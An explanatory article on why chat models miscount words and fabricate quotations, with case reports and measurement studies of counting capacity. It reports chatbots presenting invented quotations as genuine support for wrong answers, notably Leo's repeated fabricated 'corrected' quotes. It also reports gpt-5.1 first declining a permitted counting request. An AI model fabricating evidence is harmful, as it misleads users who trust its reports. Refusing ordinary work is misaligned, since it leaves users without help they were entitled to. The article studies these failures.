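# Why chat language models miscount words in a text and invent quotations to support the count

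## The two errors and how a chat model reads text

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are language models that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and answer in conversation. When a user asks how often a word occurs in a text, a chat model may miscount, which means it states the wrong number. When the user asks to see the places, the model may invent quotations, which means it presents sentences as copied from the text although the text does not contain them. A quotation counts as invented only if its words are missing from the source, so a changed comma, capital or space is not enough.

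A similar error with letters drew wide attention in August 2024, when the Language Log post *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* collected reports of chatbots that found two r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that a chat model receives text in chunks that hide most single letters. This explanation does not simply carry over to counting words, because the chunks leave most common words recognisable.

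### A constructed example

The passage below is made up, and so are the question and the replies.

> Light from a street lamp fell across the steps. Marta knocked lightly and waited. Upstairs, a second light came on. It was some time before the hall light followed and the door opened.

A user gives a chat model this passage and asks how many times the word "light" occurs. The model answers five. The user asks for the sentences, and the model lists these:

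1. "Light from a street lamp fell across the steps."
2. "Upstairs, a second light came on."
3. "She could see a light under the door."
4. "It was some time before the hall light followed and the door opened."
5. "The light went out again almost at once."

Items 3 and 5 do not appear in the passage. The word "light" appears there three times, and once more as part of "lightly". Because the count of five matches the five items listed, a reader would only notice the error by checking the passage.

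To answer correctly, the model has to find the occurrences, add them up, state the total and copy out the right stretches of text. The wrong "five" does not show which step failed. The model may have matched something else as well as "lightly", or it may have had the right total available and written another number. There is some evidence for both kinds of failure. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models may overlook instances of a word in long paragraphs. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) could read the correct count from the internal numbers of models that went on to state a wrong one. A list and its total can also disagree within the visible answer. A commenter on Language Log described asking a chatbot how many of something there were and getting a list with the wrong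 number beside it.

### What counts as an occurrence

An occurrence is one place in a text where the target word stands, under a stated rule. Without the rule there is no true count to miss. Four reasonable rules give three different totals for the example:

| Rule | Matches in the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole word, capitals ignored | "Light", "light", "light" | 3 |
| Whole word, capitals must match | "light", "light" | 2 |
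| Letters anywhere, capitals ignored | "Light", "lightly", "light", "light" | 4 |
| Letters anywhere, capitals must match | "lightly", "light", "light" | 3 |

None of them gives five. Two of them give three but count different places, so a model can give the expected total while counting "lightly" and skipping the capitalised "Light". A reader could detect this error only from a list of the places counted.

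For a question about "the word light", the natural rule is to count only the whole word, ignoring capitals and leaving out longer words such as "lightly" and the plural "lights". A program also needs to know where a word begins and ends. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) defines a word, in scripts that put spaces between words, as the longest unbroken run of letters and their attached marks, such as accents. Under that definition, which works well here, "light-blue" and "light's" each contain an occurrence of "light", because the hyphen and the apostrophe end the run. Someone who wants to exclude such cases has to say so before the count starts.

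### Tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, with a number that identifies it. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* shows a typical tokenizer cutting "The tokenizer rocks." into "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop. Each space is attached to the start of the next word. The model's reply is also a list of token numbers, which software turns back into text. The vocabulary, the set of available tokens, is fixed before training. University of New Mexico teaching material gives its size as 100,277 for GPT-4 and 200,019 for GPT-5.

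An English word usually has several entries in such a vocabulary. Most tokenizers keep one entry with a leading space and another without, and "The", "the" and "THE" are typically separate entries too, which makes up to six forms per word. Land and Meister looked up the 10,000 most frequent English words in cl100k, the vocabulary that GPT-4 uses. It holds 3,784 of them as single tokens, in 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 of them in all six forms. Two forms of a word may have no tokens in common. For example, "together" can be one token after a space, but "to" plus "gether" without one. In cl100k, 5,178 words change in this way between a single token and two or more. Punctuation adds more variants. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, wrote "strawberry" in sixteen ways, changing only the capitals and the character in front, and needed 22 different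 tokens to cover them.

Tokenizers also differ. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows "RUNNING" as one token in Google's Gemma 2, two in Meta's Llama 3 and three in Mistral's models, although all of them encode "running" as one token. Claude's tokenizer seems to use yet another scheme. Land and Meister built a tokenizer that marks word boundaries and capitals with separate codes, and they based it partly on attempts to reverse-engineer Claude's. Their figures for cl100k are therefore weak evidence about Claude.

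In the example, a GPT-4-style vocabulary represents the three occurrences of "light" with two different tokens, "Light" without a leading space and " light" with one. "Lightly" may be a single token or " light" followed by "ly", and in the second case the rule excludes a token identical to one it counts. A model has to learn from its training data which tokens belong to the same word. This makes the occurrences harder to find, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause of miscounts. Venkatesh traced none of the failure to tokenization in lists that repeat one word, though such lists are simpler than prose in which the word's form varies.

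### Layers, the residual stream and attention

Each token number selects an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token. Lists of 4,096 numbers are common in models that anyone can download. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model carries at each token position. The model then passes this list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it, in two steps:

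$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, Attn is attention, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms the numbers at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, explains that after any layer the stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This additive structure lets researchers ask at which layer a count appears and at which a wrong number takes over.

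Attention moves information between positions. At position $t$ the model computes a query, and at each position it can draw on, a key and a value; all three are lists of numbers derived from the residual stream. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets:

$$\mathrm{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

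In these formulas, $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Each layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel and adds their results to the stream. For the question about "light", a head could place most of its weight on the positions where the word appears. But the average of three identical values equals the average of five, which is one reason attention is limited in its ability to count.

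The condition $s \le t$ means that attention heads read only the current position and those before it, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. If the user pastes the passage first and then asks about "light", the model processes the whole passage without any information about which word it will have to count. If the question comes first, the model can use it while processing the passage.

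### How the reply comes about

The model uses the final state of the residual stream at the last position to score each token in the vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In greedy output it always picks the most probable token, while in sampled output it draws at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the correct count is "three", but the model gives "five" a probability of 50 percent, "four" 30 percent and "three" 20 percent. Greedy output is then wrong every time, and sampled output is right about once in five tries. A reader of Language Log saw something similar in 2024, when Google's Gemini offered several drafts of its answer about "strawberry", only one of which was correct. On a second run, all the drafts were wrong.

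Users of a chat service rarely control this choice. Developers could once control it for most models by changing settings such as the temperature, which makes the draw more or less random. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit those settings. With such a model, a single reply is a poor measure of how often the error occurs.

The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes input for those that follow. In the example, "five" is already in the text when the list begins. After the model has quoted the only three genuine sentences with "light", the list is still two short of five. A plausible fourth and fifth sentence would continue the text smoothly. The model can't go back and delete "five", although it can write a correction if one is probable enough. This makes invented quotations possible, but experiments are needed to test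 whether the earlier number causes them.

A direct answer is a number given with no written steps before it, so any counting has to happen inside the model's layers. In thinking mode, the model writes out reasoning first and can use those tokens as input, for instance to go through the passage sentence by sentence. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, notes that the tokens a model generates can include internal reasoning that does not appear in the answer, so a bare "five" on the screen may not be a direct answer.

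By the end of 2026 thinking has become the normal setting for many models, but they do not always use it. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, developers cannot switch thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, whereas it is off by default in the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also explains that Claude models judge each request and may answer a simple factual question directly, with no reasoning. How readily this happens depends on a setting called effort. Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default and may then skip thinking for simple queries, and a question about how many times a word occurs looks like one.

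A model with tools can use an outside program instead of counting words itself. It writes a request, such as a few lines of code that count a word, and the program runs the code and returns the result as text. The model still has to write the right request and report the result faithfully.

### Quoting from a supplied text and from memory

In the example, the whole passage is in the model's input, and attention can reach every word. The model copies from the passage partly through induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If token B came right after token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, these heads raise the score of B, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) summarises. Once the model has written "Upstairs, a second", the earlier occurrence of those words makes " light" a very probable next token. The tendency to copy is strong in the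 middle of a sentence and much weaker at its start, where many first words are possible. No sentence in the passage begins with "She", so if the model opens item 3 with that word, it continues with what usually comes next in a story about a woman at a door. The model produces genuine and invented quotations by the same procedure, and it generates the quotation marks as tokens like any others.

Quoting from memory is a different task. If a user asks for the lines in *Hamlet* that contain "light" and supplies no text, attention has no copy of the play to draw on. The words have to come from the model's parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the multi-layer perceptrons as the part that often retrieves stored facts. An invented line may then reflect a gap in what the model learned, which can't explain the error when the passage is in the input. The two tasks can also overlap.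 Some services pass the model only selected excerpts of a long uploaded document, so the user wrongly believes it has the full text. And when the user supplies an altered version of a famous passage, both the supplied wording and the memorised wording influence what the model writes.

### Why a text search does not make these errors

A text search goes through the passage character by character. Each time it finds the letters of "light" with no other letter directly before or after them, it records the position and adds one to a counter. At the end it prints the total and copies the sentence around each recorded position from the source. The total matches the number of recorded positions because the same step produces both, and the sentences are genuine because the program can only copy them. A similar program can check a model's reply by searching the source for the exact text of each quotation.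 In the example, it finds items 1, 2 and 4 but not 3 and 5.

A search can still give a different count from the one someone wanted. It misses a misspelt "lihgt", or a "light" that a line break has split in two. The search box in a word processor or browser will usually find four matches in the example, since most match letters even inside longer words and ignore capitals by default.

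## Reported cases from everyday use

Some users have checked a chatbot's count with a short search program and published both numbers. Most of these reports are about letters, because a question about "strawberry" made letter counting a popular test, but a few are about words, code or quotations.

### "Strawberry" and the Declaration of Independence

The Argument, an online magazine, calls the number of r's in "strawberry" the internet's "canonical example" of strange AI failures in 2024. That August, Language Log reprinted a dialogue from the magazine *Inc.* in which a user spelled out the word and counted three r's. ChatGPT replied that this was a clever way of splitting up the word, but that the word still had two r's. By December some chatbots answered correctly, though the answer could depend on the wording. ChatGPT was correct when a Language Log commenter asked for "instances of the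 letter R", but replied "two" when the commenter asked "How many Rs are in strawberry?"

In the Language Log post *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (5 December 2024), the linguist Mark Liberman describes asking ChatGPT-4o how many times the letter "e" occurs in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT went through the sentence word by word and gave a total of 56, but the correct answer is 50. It left out some words and miscounted ten others, eight too high and two too low. For example, it found three e's in "becomes" and none in "powers". It also added wrongly, since Liberman's program found that ChatGPT's own figures add up to 55. Tokens could explain a wrong figure for a single word, but not the faulty addition. When Liberman asked again for a total, ChatGPT gave 50, along with a few lines of code that count the letter correctly.

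Liberman put the same sentence to other chatbots later that month, in Language Log's *AI counting again* (2024) and Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (2024). Google's Gemini 2.0 miscounted the e's as well. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also failed on whole words:

| Chatbot | Item counted | Answer | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | letter "e" | 56, then 50 | 50 |
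| Grok | letter "e" | 21 | 50 |
| Grok | letter "h" | 4, then 17 | 27 |
| Grok | word "the" | too low | 9 |
| Grok | word "of" | too high | 5 |

The two word counts are the cases most similar to the question about "light". Counting longer words that contain the target word explains neither of Grok's errors. A search for the letters of "the" would also find "them", "they" and "another", which would make the count too high, but Grok's count was too low. Grok's count of "of" was too high, but the sentence has no longer words containing "of" that could have been included.

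A commenter suggested that Grok had counted the h's in the wrong sentence, because the question itself contains four lower-case h's. Liberman then asked more explicitly and got 17, which fits neither sentence. Liberman also at first overlooked that Grok had written "Wen" instead of "When" at the start of the famous sentence when reproducing it from memory.

Chatbots miscount their own writing too. In *ChatGPT cannot count words or produce word-count-limited text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking for a 500-word summary of *Twelfth Night* with the word count at the end. ChatGPT reported 538 words, but the user's word processor counted 355.

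### "Blueberry", asked many times

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT told users that "blueberry", which has two b's, has three. One user argued the point repeatedly and typed the word in several ways, including some that turn each letter into a separate token, but ChatGPT still answered three. The grouping of letters into tokens therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It was also unclear which model had answered, because ChatGPT used a router that sent some questions to a model that reasons first and others to a smaller, faster one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the router had been broken at the time.

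A blogger then used a script to ask ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI the same question about "blueberry", running 274 trials with default settings. Most of the models were right every time, including some that wrote no reasoning first. GPT-5 Chat was often wrong, even though the script requested it by name and so bypassed ChatGPT's router. The trials showed that the error was not common to all language models, which a single viral screenshot could not have shown.

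Some of the wrong replies included made-up evidence. In one, GPT-5 Chat stated that "blueberry" has three b's and then wrote the word out three times, misspelling it the last time as "blueberrby" and so adding a third b. Other replies also began with "three" but then went through the word letter by letter and corrected the number to two. So a wrong number at the start of a reply can lead to invented evidence, but doesn't always.

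### A list that is shorter than its total

*LLMs do not understand numbers*, a blog post of 27 November 2025, describes a request to OpenAI's gpt-5.1 to count the functions, types and imports in a piece of code and list their names. The model first declined, replying that the code was too long to count accurately by hand. When the user insisted, it gave a count of 82 functions but listed 68 names, and a count of 54 imports but listed 55. For types, both numbers were eight.

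For functions and imports, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. The post gives no true counts, so it doesn't show whether the model missed functions, overstated the total or did both. Both numbers for types are eight, but this doesn't show that the code contains eight types.

The output places each number before its list, yet gpt-5.1 stopped 14 names short of the stated 82. If that order alone made a model fill up the list, it should have continued to 82, inventing names if necessary. The case is evidence against the idea that an early number always determines the length of what follows, though a model may handle a long list in a fixed format differently from a few quoted sentences. The post concludes much more broadly that language models are bad at any task that involves the meaning of numbers, but one output is too little evidence for that.

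### Invented quotations in a chat and in a newspaper

Chat models also invent quotations when users have not asked for a count. On 3 April 2026 a user asked Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser, whether Mr. Earnshaw in *Wuthering Heights* could have walked to Liverpool and back in three days. The user later posted the whole conversation on Brave's forum under the title *Leo making up quotations* (2026).

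Leo first put the distance at 100 to 130 miles each way. The user objected that the distance in the novel is sixty. Leo then quoted a line, supposedly from chapter 4, in which Earnshaw walks "sixty miles there and back", and concluded that each way was thirty miles. When the user could not find the line, Leo withdrew it, suggested that it came from an abridged or adapted version, and quoted another. The user could not find a phrase from that reply either, and supplied two details from the printed book: the phrase "sixty miles each way" and a three-day absence. Leo then presented a "Correct Quote" that added both details to the line it had quoted before.

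None of the three passages is in the novel. The last, which the model produced after the user asked for a correction, is the hardest to recognise as invented because it contains a genuine phrase that the user had just typed. The user had not pasted in the novel, so the model had to quote from memory and failed.

Eleven days later, on 14 April 2026, an invented quotation appeared in print on page A7 of *The New York Times*. According to the blog post *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the newspaper's Canada bureau chief quoted Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May. In the editors' note, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, the newspaper said that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and "rendered"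 the summary "as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked it. The corrected article quotes a speech from April, in which Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats" for these politicians.

A reader who knew Poilievre's opinions might not have noticed anything odd about the quotation, because it was meant to summarise them. Only a comparison with the actual speech could expose it. The newspaper did not name the tool, so outsiders cannot repeat the request.

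### The closest case to a count with invented support

None of these cases includes every step of the constructed example, from a wrong word count to invented sentences that support it. *Generative AI for corpus approaches to discourse studies* (Curry, Baker and Brookes, 2024) reports the closest case. In 2023 the linguists gave ChatGPT 4 material that researchers had already analysed by hand, and compared the results.

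In one test, linguists gave ChatGPT 106 lines of newspaper text containing the word "homosexuals" and asked how many directly related Islam to homosexuality. The manual analysis had found eight. ChatGPT found seven, but none of them was among the eight, and the linguists saw no relevant link in any of them. They then asked how the seven lines referred to the relationship. ChatGPT sorted them into five groups and described one line as encouraging hatred of homosexuals "in relation to Islam", although the line concerned a British law and did not mention Islam. It also misquoted that line, changing "made" to "move", even though the correct wording was in its input.

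The linguists asked ChatGPT to try again with a lower temperature. It returned five lines, only one of which had appeared in its earlier answer, with a note that none of them was directly related to Islam.

In another test they asked ChatGPT to find all the direct and indirect questions in five extracts from economics articles. The manual analysis had found 47. ChatGPT returned 42, of which only 28 matched. Another five were genuine passages that the manual analysis had not classed as questions, one was a near-repeat, and eight were not in the extracts. ChatGPT had therefore missed 19 questions, but its total was only five short because it included 14 passages that didn't match. Errors in single extracts also partly cancelled out in the total, since ChatGPT returned 15 questions for one extract that contained ten and six for another that contained ten.

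ChatGPT's eight invented quotations stayed closer to the text than Leo's did. ChatGPT turned statements into questions by adding a question mark or a few words, such as "true?" at the end of a genuine sentence. That quotation counts as invented because of the added word, not the question mark. A program that searches the text for each quotation would miss some errors that a careful reader would catch, such as the near-repeat, in which ChatGPT only dropped the word "First" from the start of a genuine sentence.

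In both tests ChatGPT had to judge what a passage meant or did, which is harder than recognising a given word. The results show that ChatGPT can support a plausible number with false evidence even when the text is in the input, but not that it would do the same with a plain word count.

### What the cases leave open

A published transcript can prove that an error happens and show its form. It can't show how often the error happens, because people rarely publish the replies that were right. Press Gazette includes the Poilievre quotation in its tracker of newsroom mistakes, described by Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, and invites readers to send in more failures, but no tracker of this kind counts the AI-assisted articles without errors. Collections of famous cases also overrepresent striking errors, such as invented names and numbers. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and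 Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on reporting questions about 300 documents, and most of the errors they found involved no invented names or numbers.

Willison quotes the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, who complains that people now use "hallucination" for any error or imperfect summary. In Caulfield's example, Google's AI Mode usually handled a piece of misinformation correctly but sometimes repeated it from web pages. Those wrong answers had a source, unlike the passages that Leo invented. Readers can't judge how common invented quotations are from reports that use one word for both.

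Random variation also makes single replies hard to interpret. Mayring, in *Qualitative Content Analysis With ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 on 24 March 2024 which stresses an unemployed teacher mentions in an interview. It listed five, but the same request a day later produced ten, some of which were not stresses. Accounts of a repeated test can also differ. Brookes (2024), in *Concordance analysis is still something that humans do best*, recalls that ChatGPT's second attempt at the newspaper lines gave "a completely different set of results", whereas the original paper reports that the two attempts had one line in common.

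Missing settings make it even harder to find a cause. The Leo transcript does not name the underlying model, and many GPT-5 users could not know which model the router had sent their question to. Curry and colleagues recorded their settings but changed the temperature and the wording together, so readers cannot tell from the second attempt which change mattered.

A well-known question can be a poor test. In the blueberry trial, nine of the ten models, including GPT-5 Chat, answered the strawberry question correctly in all 100 attempts. Developers may have put that question into the training data, which would explain why GPT-5 Chat failed on "blueberry". A general improvement in spelling could also have played a part, since Liberman found in December 2024 that ChatGPT-4o could count other letters in single words. But a commenter reported the same day that ChatGPT found two r's in "cranberry",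 which has three. A correct answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence either way, and a newly written passage is a better test.

Old cases are also weak evidence about new models. In early 2025, Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* advised caution about any current system's answer to a counting question. Even then, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came close on a letter-position task that GPT-4o got wrong. The Argument later found that ChatGPT still failed at simple letter counts when models were already solving historic problems in mathematics. The latest dated case here is from April 2026, and no dated case tests the models available at the end of that year.

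## Experiments that measure counting errors

In a counting experiment, a program generates texts for which the correct count is known, asks a model the same question about each one, and records every reply, right or wrong. Unlike a collection of published transcripts, these records can be used to calculate an error rate.

### Counting listed words in paragraphs

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, describes the experiment closest to the question about "light". The researchers took paragraphs from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and asked models to count how often the one, three or six most frequent words appeared in each. Short paragraphs ranged from 50 to 150 and long ones from 150 to 400, presumably in words. The prompt named the words first and gave the paragraph last. It also told the model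 to think step by step, so the models did not answer directly.

The texts were all in lower case, with a space before and after every word. Each word therefore had the same tokens wherever it occurred, so differences like the one between "Light" and " light" can't explain the errors.

The researchers used 20 paragraphs for each setting and gave each model five tries per paragraph. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs for which at least one of the five tries got every requested count right:

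| Model | 1 word, short | 1 word, long | 3 words, short | 3 words, long | 6 words, short | 6 words, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 85 | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 55 | 95 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 | 90 | 90 | 65 | 70 | 25 |
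| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 95 | 90 | 55 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95 | 65 | 70 | 15 | 45 | 5 |

Counting a model as correct if it succeeds once in five tries is a generous standard. A model with a 45 percent chance of being right on each independent try would score 95 percent, even though a user who asked it once would get a wrong count more often than not. A score of 95 percent could therefore reflect a single-try accuracy anywhere from about 45 to 95 percent.

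Most models score lower as the number of words they have to count rises. The researchers suggest that models have trouble keeping track of several counts at once, but much of the fall could have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model counts any one word correctly 65 percent of the time. By the five-try standard, it would score 99 percent with one word and 32 percent with six, because all six counts have to be right in the same try. On the long paragraphs, GPT-4o scored 100 percent with one word and 30 percent with six.

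Longer paragraphs also lowered most scores. Gemma 3 fell from 70 to 15 percent on three words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80 to 40 percent on six. A longer paragraph gives the model more text to search and usually more occurrences to count, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. With only 20 paragraphs per setting, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so the table doesn't reliably rank the models in the middle.

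OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made almost no errors at these lengths. But o1's accuracy fell below 40 percent when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs with a minimum size of 2,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which also reasons before answering, did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash when counting three or six words.

Some of the errors may occur because the scoring program counts only whole-word matches, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to leave out longer words that contain the target word.

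The same researchers also had models count a single frequent character in paragraphs from the same collection. Only o1 solved every paragraph. GPT-4o solved 15 percent at both lengths, and o3 solved 80 percent of the short paragraphs and 45 percent of the long ones. The researchers take this as a sign that tokenization makes letters harder to count than words. But the totals are also much larger, since a common letter may occur 40 times or more in a hundred words of English, while the most common word usually occurs fewer than ten times.

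### Tests of the usual explanations

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2025) examined three popular explanations for what they call word-based counting failures, which include miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The proposed causes are tokenization, model architecture and training data. All three explanations imply that the weakness comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that developers probably can't avoid it later.

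Xu and Ma tested these explanations in several evaluation settings and rejected the idea of an inherent deficiency. Models specialised in mathematics or programming also failed at simple counting, so their skill at much harder problems did not carry over. Xu and Ma then compared ways to improve the answers, including further training and worked examples in the prompt. Getting the model to reason before it answered was the most reliable and efficient method.

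A model that can count correctly once it reasons doesn't lack the ability altogether. Tokenization or architecture could still make errors more likely, or limit how high a model can count. Counting the letters in a word like "strawberry" can't reveal such a limit, because the totals are too small.

### Stable Counting Capacity

In May 2026, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* introduced a test that adds items to a list until the model fails to count them. They call the result Stable Counting Capacity. The model receives a list such as "a, a, a, a, a" and must reply with the number of items. Every item counts, so the model doesn't have to search for some and leave out others. Dai and Fan tested 126 model variants without tools.

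The test proceeds in tiers. Each tier has a central length $L$, which is 32 in the first, and a program draws 16 random lengths between $0.8L$ and $1.2L$. The score is the normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between answer and true count, divided by the central length:

$$\mathrm{nMAE}(L) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\frac{|\hat{x}_k - x_k|}{L}$$

Here $x_k$ is the true number of items in row $k$ and $\hat{x}_k$ is the model's answer. If the error is below 0.05, the model passes and moves on to longer rows. If it fails, the test narrows the limit by repeatedly trying lengths between the longest tier passed and the shortest tier failed. A model that fails the first tier gets the result "below 32".

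In the first tier the rows have between 26 and 38 items. The error is the sum of the 16 misses divided by 16 × 32, or 512, so a model passes if its misses add up to 25 or less. Four invented sets of answers show what this allows:

| Answers to the 16 rows | Sum of misses | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one too low | 16 | 0.031 | pass |
| 12 exact, 4 wrong by five | 20 | 0.039 | pass |
| "32" every time | about 51 | about 0.10 | fail |
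| 15 exact, one "100" for a row of 36 | 64 | 0.125 | fail |

So a model can pass without getting any answer exactly right, or fail because one answer is far off. The tolerance also grows with the length of the rows, and at a central length of 300, a model passes with an average error of just under 15.

The models counted accurately up to a limit, then often jumped to a round number such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far away. The most frequent wrong answer was 500. Dai and Fan also compared models with their reasoning variants. The variants often used several times as many tokens, but their counting limits were only slightly higher or even lower.

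### The revised test

The latest version of the study, retitled *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), has a stricter test and a narrower conclusion. Dai and Fan ask about every length once, starting from a single item, and accept only the exact number. They then use a statistical fit to find the length that best separates mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones, and take this length as the model's counting capacity. A single wrong answer does not determine the capacity, because almost every model gives one well before it starts to fail consistently.

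Dai and Fan tested 205 models this way, many of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements. Some measurements ended because the model ran out of tokens. Among those that ended because of wrong answers, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80 percent to below 20 percent within about a tenth of the capacity, so a model with a capacity of 100 would go from usually right to usually wrong within roughly ten items.

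| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Small differences in this table mean little, since repeated scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to its successors is far larger than that. Dai and Fan wrote in the first version that newer models often have larger capacities. With more models, they found only a slow rise, from a median of 35 for the four measured models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026.

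The study covers several models from around mid-2026, but not Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 items, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, and Grok 4.6 reached 226.

Larger models tend to count further. Across the 103 models whose size is public, capacity had a correlation of 0.69 with the number of parameters. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, lost count after two items, and the next smallest, with 3 billion, reached 24. But Llama 3.1 reached 21 items with 8 billion parameters and only 16 with 70 billion.

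The symbols in the row also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the items, but only up to 19 with section signs (§). The number of tokens explained little of this variation. Dai and Fan repeated the test with eleven kinds of row on 16 models, and the models ranked in roughly the same order each time.

Wrong answers beyond the capacity followed two patterns. Either a model gave the same round number for many different lengths, or its answers were off by a fixed round amount. In one scan, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors beyond its capacity, and 32 of those answers were exactly 100 too low. An answer of 199 for a row of 299 items has the right last digit and doesn't look like a guess.

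### Why Dai and Fan changed their conclusion

In the first version, Dai and Fan concluded that models cannot reliably carry out even simple rules over many steps. They then tested three models on other long tasks, and the results contradicted this. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of statements, each naming the next word to look up. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count only about 90 identical items, followed chains of about 300 links.

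According to Dai and Fan, the difference is that each link contains its own words, so a model that writes down the word it has reached can find its place again. In a row of identical letters, a note such as "40 so far" doesn't show which letter was the fortieth. The latest version therefore applies the limit only to totals of this kind and treats any wider importance for long tasks as a hypothesis.

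Dai and Fan also weakened their claim that counting may draw on the same limited resource as other tasks. In the first version, GPT-5.4 mini counted less accurately when it had to answer a reasoning or coding question at the same time. For the latest version, they ran five scans per condition on two other models. In each model, only one kind of extra task lowered counting capacity more than the control tasks did, and in one model the difference was too small to be clear.

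### Reasoning and copying in the same study

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models had run out of tokens while reasoning, but when Dai and Fan gave them four times as many, the median gain was only one item.

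This seems to conflict with Xu and Ma, who found reasoning to be the best remedy, but the materials differ. A model can write out and number the letters of "strawberry", checking each one against the word, but it has nothing to check against when the items are identical.

For 117 of the measurements with reasoning, Dai and Fan could read what the model had written before it answered. They classified 697 of these texts that led to a wrong answer or to none:

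- In 434 of them, the visible reasoning did not lead to the number that the model gave.
- In 57, the model named a number before counting anything, and every later check agreed with it.
- In 125, the model wrote out its own numbered list and stopped at a round total.
- In 96, the list ran past the true end of the row. One model counted all the way to 1,000 before it noted that it still had to count the actual items.

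The last three groups resemble the constructed example, in which a false total comes with matching evidence. In the 57 cases the number came first, while in the 221 cases with a list the model counted its own writing instead of the input. Visible reasoning is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, because some providers show a summary and a model may not write down everything that affects the result. Models also gave correct answers without visibly counting every word. One model stopped its tally at 93 and then gave the correct total of 198.

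Dai and Fan also asked two models to copy a row without counting it. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied rows of up to 420 items exactly but left out blocks of 50 to 200 items from longer ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was exact up to 448 items, then added as many as 475 that were not in the input. The experiment shows that a model can add material to a text it is asked to copy, even with the whole text in its input, although the added items here repeated the same letter as the rest and were not new words.

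### WhatCounts

*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tested whether it matters what a model counts, which experiments with rows of one letter cannot show. Each list in its WhatCounts dataset contains one kind of item: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers, or emojis and other symbols. The items are separated by vertical bars, with no duplicates, and the question follows the list, for example "How many chemicals are above?"

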